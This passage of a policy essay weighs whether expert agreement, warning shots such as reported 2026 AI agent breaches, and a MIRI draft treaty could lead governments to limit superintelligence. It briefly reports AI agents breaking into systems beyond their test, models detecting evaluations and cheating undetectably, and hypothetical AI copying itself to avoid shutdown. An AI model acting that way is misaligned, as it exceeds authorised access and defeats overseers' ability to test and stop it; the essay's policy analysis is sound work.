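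In a second experiment, the researchers offered randomly chosen mayors information about research on taxpayer reminder letters, a cheap way to collect more tax. Learning about the research raised the chance that a municipality adopted the letters by 10 percentage points, which means that about one in ten mayors who learned about it acted because of it.

This is encouraging for Segerie, because the mayors were chosen at random and the researchers measured what the municipalities did. But reminder letters are an easy case. A mayor can send them without anyone else's agreement, they cost little, and they bring in money within months. A limit on AI would require a government to give up much more, and would be worth less if rival states ignored it. Researchers also cannot show officials trials in which some countries restricted superintelligence and others did not. The size of the effect therefore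 does not carry over to AI. Officials will probably still listen to research on AI, and many who accept it will probably still not act.

Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, asked policymakers, practitioners and researchers at workshops run by development banks to predict the effects of aid programmes, then showed them study results and asked again. Participants revised their predictions more when the results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain each result was.

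Officials biased towards good news would react too little to warnings about AI. Officials who neglect uncertainty might take a rough estimate of extinction risk too seriously, or treat a few reassuring tests as proof that a model is safe. However, Vivalt and Coville studied programmes with measurable effects, and people may react differently to a danger that nobody has observed.

Segerie cites research on voters in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, a well-tested method of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He infers that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, and that officials need to hear a message repeatedly from independent sources. ControlAI's success rate in getting signatures looks far better, but a signature does not show how much the signer's beliefs changed.

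### What expert agreement can tell an official

ControlAI relies heavily on other people's authority. García Martínez found that when she said AI posed an extinction risk, lawmakers asked her to prove it. She then showed them a one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with its signatories, who included Nobel laureates and the heads of the main AI companies. Some lawmakers suspected the companies of exaggerating the risk to attract investors. She answered that independent scientists had signed too, and that some employees had given up millions of dollars to speak out.

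Famous people signed the statement, but it contains no evidence. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, has much more evidence and a more cautious message. Bengio chairs it, over 100 experts contributed, and its advisers come from more than 30 countries. Like the separate UN scientific panel that he also belongs to, it does not recommend policies.

The 2026 edition can show officials that specialists from many countries take loss of control seriously enough to study it. It judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were improving at relevant skills, such as working without supervision. It also warned, as the UN panel later did, that models can detect when someone is testing them. It could not estimate the likelihood of losing control, because experts disagree widely and have no past cases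 from which to calculate a rate. It also could not identify which future model would be the first dangerous one.

Lawmakers hear the same caution from their own advisers. The House of Lords Library tells members that experts have identified theoretical ways people could lose control of AI, but that the likelihood and severity of this are uncertain. It adds that in October 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, included loss of control among potential future threats. A lawmaker could reasonably conclude from such a briefing both that the subject deserves attention and that a ban would be premature.

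Some campaigners think the scientists are too cautious. When Bengio announced an update to the report in October 2025, the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy complained that it did not discuss superintelligence, existential risk or loss of control, Segerie recalls. A report that more than 100 experts can accept has to leave out claims that many of them doubt. But Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models safe, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Mondaq. His estimate is far more alarming than the report, but officials can more easily dismiss it as one man's opinion.

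### Ozone and climate

Scientists have persuaded governments of global dangers before, with very different results. In 1974 two chemists argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Substitutes were cheap, and the argument persuaded the United States to ban most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone.

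In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In September 1987 the Montreal Protocol set worldwide limits on the main CFCs and required rich countries to halve their use of them, even though scientists had not yet firmly established what caused the thinning. Stronger evidence followed, and in March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main ones.

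Climate scientists reached an equally broad consensus, but it had much less effect. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) wrote cautiously of a "discernible human influence" on the climate. It put the chance that people had caused most of the recent warming above 90 percent in 2007 and above 95 percent in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Over the same years governments made more and stronger pledges, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about 60 percent higher than in 1990. Late in 2025 the UN's environment agency estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5 degrees this century even if states kept all their current pledges. In the Paris Agreement they had promised to keep warming well below 2 degrees.

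Scientists have measured global warming as well as ozone loss, so a lack of measured harm doesn't explain why governments have done less about fossil fuels than about CFCs. Cost may be the more important difference. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas almost every industry used fossil fuels. Measurements can convince governments that a danger exists without making them willing to pay to remove it.

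AI resembles the ozone problem in that a few companies make the most capable systems. But as with climate, many other businesses expect to profit from the product, and nobody has a harmless substitute for superintelligence. There is also no good instrument for measuring the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute found that more capable models may cheat on tasks in ways that are harder to detect, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). If so, tests could become less reliable as models become more capable and testing becomes more important.

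In the comments on his essay, Segerie argued that governments would have to require the tests and incident reports that produce the evidence, because companies will not volunteer data that could justify restricting them. Governments measured ozone with their own instruments, but companies hold much of the evidence about AI. Governments may therefore need to be partly persuaded before they can obtain the evidence that would persuade them fully.

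### How far each kind of evidence has gone

Demonstrations have moved governments to act on dangers that resemble familiar ones. The American export controls on Mythos, for example, were aimed at cyberattacks. Raising Mythos with ministers' advisers helped Segerie discuss cybersecurity but rarely anything else, and some advisers asked whether it was "just hype". A demonstration convinces people of the particular danger it shows, and Mythos showed an AI following instructions to break into computers. Officials may learn more about loss of control from accidents in which AI acts against its developers' wishes.

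Organised voters have had a large effect on governments. In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched a campaign in which about 200,000 people asked their MPs for a climate law, and in 2008 Britain passed one with legally binding targets for cutting emissions. On AI, ControlAI's British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May 2026, but lgonza and the co-author credit these emails with winning only about five to ten of the campaign's supporters. Many people say they worry about AI when pollsters ask, but only about 1 percent of Americans named it as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll that Segerie cites. Politicians can therefore still ignore the subject without losing many votes.

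Campaigners may also find it hard to turn this worry into pressure. A commenter on Segerie's essay described a trial by the research group Social Change Lab, in which about 3,500 people read about different harms from AI. Extinction resonated least. Reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. People brought up job losses most readily, but reading about them was among the least effective ways to make people willing to act. Advocates who want voters to push for limits on superintelligence may do better to explain how a catastrophe could happen than how bad it would be.

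For each kind of evidence, the table shows the furthest stage of persuasion it has helped a government reach in the cases described here. Other causes also contributed in every case.

| Kind of evidence | Elsewhere | On loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Commitment: American export controls on Mythos | Belief, among some officials |
| Expert agreement | Commitment: climate pledges, and the 1978 ban on CFC sprays | Belief and some priority: British lawmakers and the Security Council briefing |
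| Voter pressure | Commitment: Britain's climate law | Little so far |
| Measured harm | Compliance: the Montreal Protocol | No agreed measure exists |

Measurement helped with compliance in the ozone case because it could expose cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that a banned CFC was entering the atmosphere faster than it would have if states had kept their promises, and other researchers traced much of it to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell back within about two years. The scientists could detect the gas from monitoring stations in other countries, without asking the producers for permission or trusting their records.

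## Whether a visible AI disaster would change policy

Briefings and expert reports have convinced some officials that people could lose control of AI, but hardly any government has accepted a limit on AI as a result. Many people in AI safety hope a frightening accident would do more to persuade governments. Soares doubted it after watching governments respond to COVID-19, but others think a pandemic is the wrong comparison.

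### Three Mile Island or COVID-19

A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, compared an AI disaster to a nuclear accident. American nuclear scientists had assured campaigners for years that a meltdown was impossible. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody is known to have died, but according to the post, the campaigners won such heavy regulation that new plants no longer made financial sense.

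According to the author, this reaction differed from the one to COVID-19 because people had someone to blame. Most people see a pandemic as a natural event, whereas a reactor has an owner. If AI from a company like Google or Facebook killed millions, politicians would compete to condemn it, and any firm wanting to build something similar would face enormous costs. The author did not expect a wise response. It would resemble the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included a war in the wrong country and powerful new agencies.

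Three Mile Island is weaker evidence for this claim than it seems. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the accident because costs were rising and demand for electricity was slowing, and France kept building them through the 1980s. Commenters on the LessWrong post added that nuclear weapons programmes had largely escaped regulation, and that a country can prevent meltdowns at home without anyone else's agreement. It can't protect itself this way from an uncontrollable AI built abroad.

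The response to the September 11 attacks in 2001 is a more encouraging precedent for global institutions. Seventeen days after the attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime. But that order targeted private groups that all five permanent members opposed, whereas a limit on advanced AI would restrain leading companies in two of those countries.

The LessWrong post also expresses doubt that such a disaster would happen, because an AI that could kill millions of people of its own accord could probably kill everyone, leaving nobody to regulate it.

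### Why a warning might be wasted

One commenter replied that a disaster could plausibly delay dangerous AI or bring it closer. The commenter was more confident that it would not turn a society that was failing badly into one that handled AI reasonably well. A disaster would tip the balance only if the society was "already very close to a success trajectory". The commenter's reason was that good policy depends on getting many things right, and a disaster changes only how frightened people are.

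Fear could also make things worse. The countries most likely to respond with strict rules may be the ones with the most careful developers, and those rules would help careless developers elsewhere catch up. Governments in a panic could adopt bad rules that are hard to undo, or take over the technology and build it themselves. The only helpful disaster the commenter could imagine was a modest accident with a narrow AI system, 20 to 40 years before AGI, that made it respectable for technical experts to discuss worse dangers.

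People may not agree that they have had a warning. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, quoted the writer Gwern Branwen, who said a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He was thinking of Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Because nothing terrible happened, anyone who was not already worried could dismiss the threats as a minor bug. The post's author was alarmed when computers began to talk fluently, but only after years of working out what that would mean, and wrote that most of this work "happened beforehand in my head".

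Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and his colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent. They expected to raise that estimate only to 0.25 percent after a series of AI accidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. Learning that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down would have raised it to 1 percent.

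Even 1 percent is far below the roughly 8 percent at which a player in the higher-stakes version of Grace's games starts to prefer mutual restraint to building alone. But these sceptics had thought hard about AI, and a frightened minister might react much more strongly than they expected to react themselves.

### What earlier crises left behind

*Preparing for a warning shot* points out that early writers on AI safety expected AI to go from harmless to unstoppable too quickly for any warning. AI has instead improved unevenly and over years, so a warning now looks more likely, but hardly anyone has worked out how to respond to one.

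Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreement on AI close to impossible in normal times, but that a crisis could briefly change this by weakening vetoes and making inaction look worse than cooperation. Their paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, was published in March 2026 by Chatham House, a policy institute in London. It examines three earlier crises in detail and mentions a few others, including Chernobyl.

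After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, states agreed to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, including one that set up a shared procedure for accident warnings. It helped that the IAEA already existed and gave them somewhere to negotiate.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 destroyed more than $2 trillion in assets and hit all the major economies at once. Governments replaced a weak international forum with the Financial Stability Board and agreed on Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. Basel III is legally binding only where countries write it into national law. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this success to shared harm, a well-understood cause, and central banks and finance ministries that could act fast. Poorer countries also suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules.

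WannaCry was malicious software that locked computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but very little changed internationally because no institution had the authority or a plan.

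COVID-19 caused an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, but states responded separately. Wilkinson and colleagues blame this on the dispute over the virus's origin, the politicisation of expertise, and the World Health Organization's lack of enforcement power. The pandemic agreement that followed is vague or non-binding on important points, such as fair access to vaccines.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most effective at changing policy where institutions, technical expertise and monitoring already exist. This resembles the LessWrong commenter's view that a warning helps only a society close to success, but it is more hopeful because governments can prepare. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties in advance, as the United States did with an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that was ready years before states adopted it in 2016.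 They also want national AI safety institutes to have a formal role in emergencies, and developers and governments to agree on ways to shut down models.

However, the study covers crises whose results were already well known, so it cannot show how much a crisis raises the odds of an agreement. Estimating that would also require examining disasters that changed little and agreements reached without a disaster. In 1979, for example, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. States banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967, before anyone was known to have put one there.

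The paper does include a failure, COVID-19, and its cases differ in scale and response. But with only three detailed cases and at least four proposed conditions for success, many explanations fit equally well. Some of its lessons also conflict. It concludes from the financial crisis that comprehensive rules are most likely when a crisis harms every major power, but from WannaCry that narrow technical crises may be easier to coordinate on than broad ones. It also credits WannaCry with helping to clarify what states should not do in cyberspace, although UN experts had developed the main norms two years before the attack.

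If these conditions are roughly right, AI is currently closer to COVID-19 than to the financial crisis. No international agency has authority over AI developers, and experts disagree about the danger. The United States and China would also be tempted to blame each other for an accident, as they did over the virus.

### Which incidents would work as warnings

Supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI development have proposed conditions that an incident must meet to be an effective warning. It must be likely, and happen early enough for governments to act. People must find it shocking, experience it as a single moment and be surprised by it, because they get used to harms that grow gradually. They must blame AI for it, rightly or wrongly, and turn against further AI development as a result. Someone must also have a workable policy ready, but that depends on preparation rather than on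 the incident.

The supporters of a halt applied these conditions to five kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | What would make it a strong warning | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that someone started with AI's help | It would be sudden, shocking and unexpected | Investigators might never prove AI's part, and doctors would use AI to fight the disease |
| AI that speeds up military targeting | Armies already use it | It spreads gradually and in secret, and commanders want more |
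| Armed robots used against civilians | The footage would be shocking | People may get used to each step, or blame the police and the manufacturer |
| AI-written software that makes drones much deadlier | Military leaders might notice a sudden leap | Governments would probably invest more in AI |
| An AI-assisted cyberattack on power, water or fuel | It would disrupt daily life, and AI's part would be fairly easy to detect | People expect such attacks, and companies offer AI as the defence |

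Each of the five disasters could fail to turn people against AI development, because an AI that does something dangerous also shows governments a power they want. An attack by a foreign enemy would be even less likely to do so, because the public would be angry at the enemy.

Earlier cyberattacks suggest that disruption matters more than technical skill. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked an American fuel pipeline's billing systems but not its controls. The operator shut the pipeline down anyway, and the panic buying that followed got the White House involved.

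The supporters of a halt conclude that perhaps no warning will ever produce an adequate response, so governments should act now. They already wanted this, and they left out the incidents closest to the danger they fear most, such as an AI escaping its developers' control. Another forum contributor thought that catching an AI copying itself out of a company's computers might be enough, because it would show both great skill and a clear conflict with its builders' wishes. But an AI that can do this may already be too capable to stop.

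A third contributor proposed calling a warning shot convincing if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development afterwards. In the US Congress, that would mean 268 of 535 members. By Segerie's count, only about 40 had spoken publicly about AGI or loss of control by mid-2026. The definition is useful because pollsters could measure it, but it is strict. An accident that led every government to require safety tests would not count if most policymakers still didn't want to stop development. A worldwide majority also would not be enough for an effective limit if most American and Chinese officials didn't want to stop.

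### The breaches of 2026 and what followed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and one of them was unreleased. Anthropic and other developers also disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents.

The Hugging Face attack met several of the conditions for an effective warning. OpenAI admitted responsibility, so nobody could deny that AI was involved, and the attack happened while people could still stop such systems. But it was less shocking than a disaster with victims, since there were no reports of deaths and most people's lives went on as before. Branwen's point also applies, because someone worried about loss of control would notice that the agents attacked a company outside the test, but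 a sceptic could answer that OpenAI had told them to hack.

The table lists the main American responses, along with measures that were already under way. Each is national or only proposed, so the last column gives the level it would reach if countries adopted it together.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Did the breaches cause it? | Comparable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | Government tests of new models by agreement with developers, and an order on voluntary reviews before release | No | Shared procedure |
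| June | A draft of what became the FRONTIER Act | No | Binding limit, if passed |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | Yes | Binding limit, if passed |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act introduced | Probably in part | Binding limit, if passed |
| September | Reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation | Disputed | Enforces existing law |
| 29 September | White House Accord signed | Probably in part | Shared procedure, but voluntary |
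| 30 September | Senate hearing on rogue AI agents | Yes | Statement |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force announced | Probably in part | Advisory body |

The measures from before July had more to do with the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model. The blogger thezvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, describes how the White House considered reviewing models before release, as regulators do with drugs, but backed away from making this compulsory. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to government testing instead. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, drew a narrow lesson from the Mythos moment, which he called "really a cyber moment".

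The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest case of an incident causing a response. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and bring in at least $500 million a year from outside customers. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut these systems down, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

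The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast noted that it covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, whereas the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Such a gap would fit the hasty response that pessimists expect, but the bill was still in committee in late November, and Congress can fix the wording before it votes.

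The FRONTIER Act fits the Chatham House finding better, since a draft already existed when the breaches happened. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since been reworking it to require more incident reporting, and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

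Anthropic's draft bill would also have done little about a breach like the one in July. It would let the government stop a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing at least $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Worrying behavior alone would not meet that threshold. Anthropic had been promoting the underlying framework since June, so the bill too began before the breaches.

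The Senate hearing on 30 September concerned who should pay when an AI agent attacks someone. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted to make companies liable, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party. A liability law would give companies a financial reason to keep their agents under control, but it would not cap what AI can do.

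It is harder to tell what prompted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, to investigate leading AI companies. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, links the investigation to the breaches. But Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also warned companies against using safety fears to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors.

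### The White House Accord

On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. They promised four layers of checks:

- internal controls on models during training and use
- a team inside each company to make sure the controls work
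- an outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members to review the audits and see that problems are fixed

One purpose of the controls is to stop models from hacking other systems or gaining access in unintended ways. This closely resembles what happened in the July breach, so the breaches probably influenced the Accord, even if the administration also had other reasons for it. But the document is one page long and unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

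The companies have since accepted deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies' board committees "will aim to" meet by the same January date to review compliance. Published audits would make it easier to tell whether the companies are keeping their promises, but the White House's statement does not commit them to publishing any.

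Trump does not seem to have changed his mind about the danger. In September he dismissed the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "Hoax". His administration ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes this change as part of a light approach to regulation. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, was told to keep the United States in the lead and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

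American voters may have more effect than the Accord. In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Many were probably thinking of electricity bills and water rather than losing control of AI, so the results are weak evidence that the breaches frightened the public. To pass any AI law, the new majorities will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

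Some members of Congress are preparing for the next AI incident. In November, more than two dozen members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to quickly investigate the causes of AI malfunctions and report its findings to Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. Chatham House recommends this kind of preparation, but a caucus cannot force a company to answer its questions.

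### What each side predicted

Soares expected a warning shot to leave governments about as incapable of handling AI as before. If he was right, the breaches should have led to scattered national measures and no joint limit, which is roughly what happened. By early December, none of the American bills described here had become law. Internationally, states had heard warnings at the Security Council in September, and the United States and China had agreed to talk, but the breaches had not led any government to accept a new limit.

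The opposite view, from the 2022 LessWrong post, was that a disaster would bring crushing costs and regulation for the company responsible and any others like it. That has not happened, but the post was about a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, and the breaches were far smaller. A commenter on the post predicted that a large AI disaster would lead to strong regulation and international agreements, that a small one would not, and that small ones were more likely. The commenter's prediction fits events best so far, although only its claims about small disasters have been tested.

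The speed of the American response is some evidence against Soares's view. Legislators wrote a bill within two days, and the companies accepted outside audits within ten weeks, whereas the ban on funding the most dangerous gain-of-function research took years. A commenter on Soares's post had suggested that a warning might make AI companies slow down even if government policy stayed the same. Some companies paused parts of their work after the breaches, but they can resume whenever they choose.

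Soares has also sounded more hopeful since 2022. In spring 2026, when the White House was considering compulsory reviews, thezvi recorded him saying that "policy stances can turn on a dime" once people recognise the dangers. The administration soon went back to voluntary tests, so its position had changed twice before the breaches happened.

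## Whether persuaded governments could agree on limits and enforce them

A government convinced of the danger could not prevent it alone, because developers in other countries could carry on. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in a 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which is mostly about violence. He argued that attacks on AI researchers by individuals would be wrong and would not work, and that only states acting together through law could stop people from building superintelligence.

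One country's restraint would not be enough, according to a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time to reach the 2025 frontier, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

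Supporters of a halt think states could enforce one because a few companies supply the necessary hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal, Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Governments that controlled those companies could count the chips as they left the factory and then track them.

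### What the MIRI draft would ban

Scher and colleagues drafted a full agreement of fifteen articles, with the United States and China as its first members. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using the models they already have.

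The cap is low by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They also say all their numbers are guesses for negotiators to revise.

To enforce the cap, members would move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared buildings. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would suit a well-funded university laboratory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives states 120 days to find and register these clusters. Inspectors could then use cameras, measure a building's power use, or rerun a declared job on their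 own machines to check that the owner had described it truthfully. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Scher and colleagues say that training a banned model on a cluster too small to monitor would be impractically slow. By their figures, sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ operations would take two years at full speed. Real training would take longer because it seldom comes close to full speed.

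However, researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two thirds every year. If that continued for four years, reaching a given level of ability would take about 1/81 of the computing it takes now. The table applies this to the draft's three thresholds.

| Operations today | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s today | Time for the same ability after four years |
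|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Runs above this need approval | 1 week | 2 hours |
| 10²³ | No further training of an existing model above this | 10 weeks | 22 hours |
| 10²⁴ | No training above this | 2 years | 9 days |

A cap on computing would therefore fail within a few years unless states also stopped the research. The draft restricts this research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers who had worked in these fields, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They concede that banning research is normally a bad idea.

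### Violations and non-members

A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation within days, and then for an inspection at short notice. If the agreement's governing council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the offender surrender chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage the offender's project through cyberattacks or bomb its data centre. They would have to explain the attack publicly, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the danger was over. The other members would promise not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression.

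States that did not join would still face all of these measures. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, and could attack their data centres on credible evidence that they were trying to build superintelligence. A member could leave only after giving twelve months' notice and handing over or disabling its chip clusters, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice and keep its reactors.

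The legal basis for attacking non-members is weak. A treaty cannot normally bind a state that has not accepted it, so the version on the book's website relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, which training a model is not. When Israel claimed self-defence after bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, and Iraq went on to pursue a bomb in secret.

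The two versions of the draft also differ on who decides. In the version on the book's website, the council has fifteen members, with seats reserved for the five permanent members of the Security Council, and a majority can order an inspection. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council begins with only the United States and China and acts by consensus, so either country could block a short-notice inspection of its own sites, much as a permanent member can use its veto at the UN. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country monitor the other with its own intelligence services. A great power is more likely to accept their version, but could also cheat more easily under it.

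### Whether a treaty would mean anything

A critic on LessWrong agreed with Yudkowsky about violence but had just as little faith in treaties, arguing that powerful states ignore international law when it suits them. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in return for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

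One reply was that a treaty, like a domestic law, is only as effective as its enforcement. Police fail to enforce many laws, yet nobody concludes that a country's legal system is a fiction or that it should stop passing laws. The Ukrainian case fits this reply rather well, because the 1994 document provided for no inspectors or automatic penalty and did not oblige anyone to send troops. The case shows that a promise without enforcement is worth little, which the MIRI draft already accepts.

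The critic also doubted that anyone would carry out the threats. An AI treaty might one day require strikes on a country with nuclear weapons, and recent leaders have tended to make large threats and then settle for less. The draft contains no good answer to this. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war, so the real penalty for cheating would be that the other country resumed its own work. That may deter a state that believes a race would kill everyone, but it would not deter one that expects to win.

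According to the critic, most governments expect that the first to build superintelligence could win outright. In the Cold War, by contrast, both sides knew that a first strike would bring devastating retaliation, and this restrained them more than any treaty did. The critic accepted that uncontrolled superintelligence would probably be a disaster for everyone, but pointed out that states act on what they believe.

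Grace's games, described earlier, show what verification would have to achieve once governments' beliefs had changed. In her version where building has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, each player does best by copying the other. A player that holds back loses 10 units if the rival builds and nothing if the rival holds back. A player that builds loses 6 units if the rival builds and 1 unit if the rival holds back. For a player unsure what the rival will do, the two choices are equally good when the chance that the rival holds back is 80 percent. A government with these payoffs should therefore keep to an agreement only if it is at least 80 percent confident that the other side is keeping to it too. Inspectors wouldn't need to catch every violation to provide that confidence, but a signature and some goodwill probably wouldn't provide it.

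The critic's technical objection was that chips are harder to police than uranium. Enriching uranium requires large, distinctive plants, whereas a determined state could spread training across tens of thousands of ordinary servers. A commenter asked what share of the world's ordinary processors this would take, since even 1 percent would be hard to hide, but nobody in the exchange had a figure. The critic's stronger point was that better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed, which is also why Scher and colleagues would restrict research.

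Finally, the critic thought an imperfectly enforced treaty might be worse than none, because the most ruthless governments would carry on in secret while the most cautious companies obeyed it. This depends on how long a secret project would take to surpass the most advanced AI built before the halt. The critic considered a gain of two years, while a commenter expected at least a decade. MIRI's estimate for a halt that only the United States and China observe is nearer the critic's figure, but it assumes that others work openly with all the chips they can buy.

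Another commenter argued that states will accept a powerful agency only if its mandate is extremely narrow. The MIRI draft tries to narrow its mandate by exempting medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other specialised uses. But it would still let an international body inspect data centres, track researchers' careers and decide which papers are too dangerous to publish. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad. States would accept a narrower mandate more readily, but it would leave out algorithms, and the table above suggests how soon that would matter.

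### What happened to earlier agreements

The nearest precedent for the MIRI draft is a plan that failed. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. It would inspect any country and punish violators, and no state could veto the punishment. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the UN, said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had once the controls were working.

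The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with the bombs banned and destroyed first. It also refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it got no further. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

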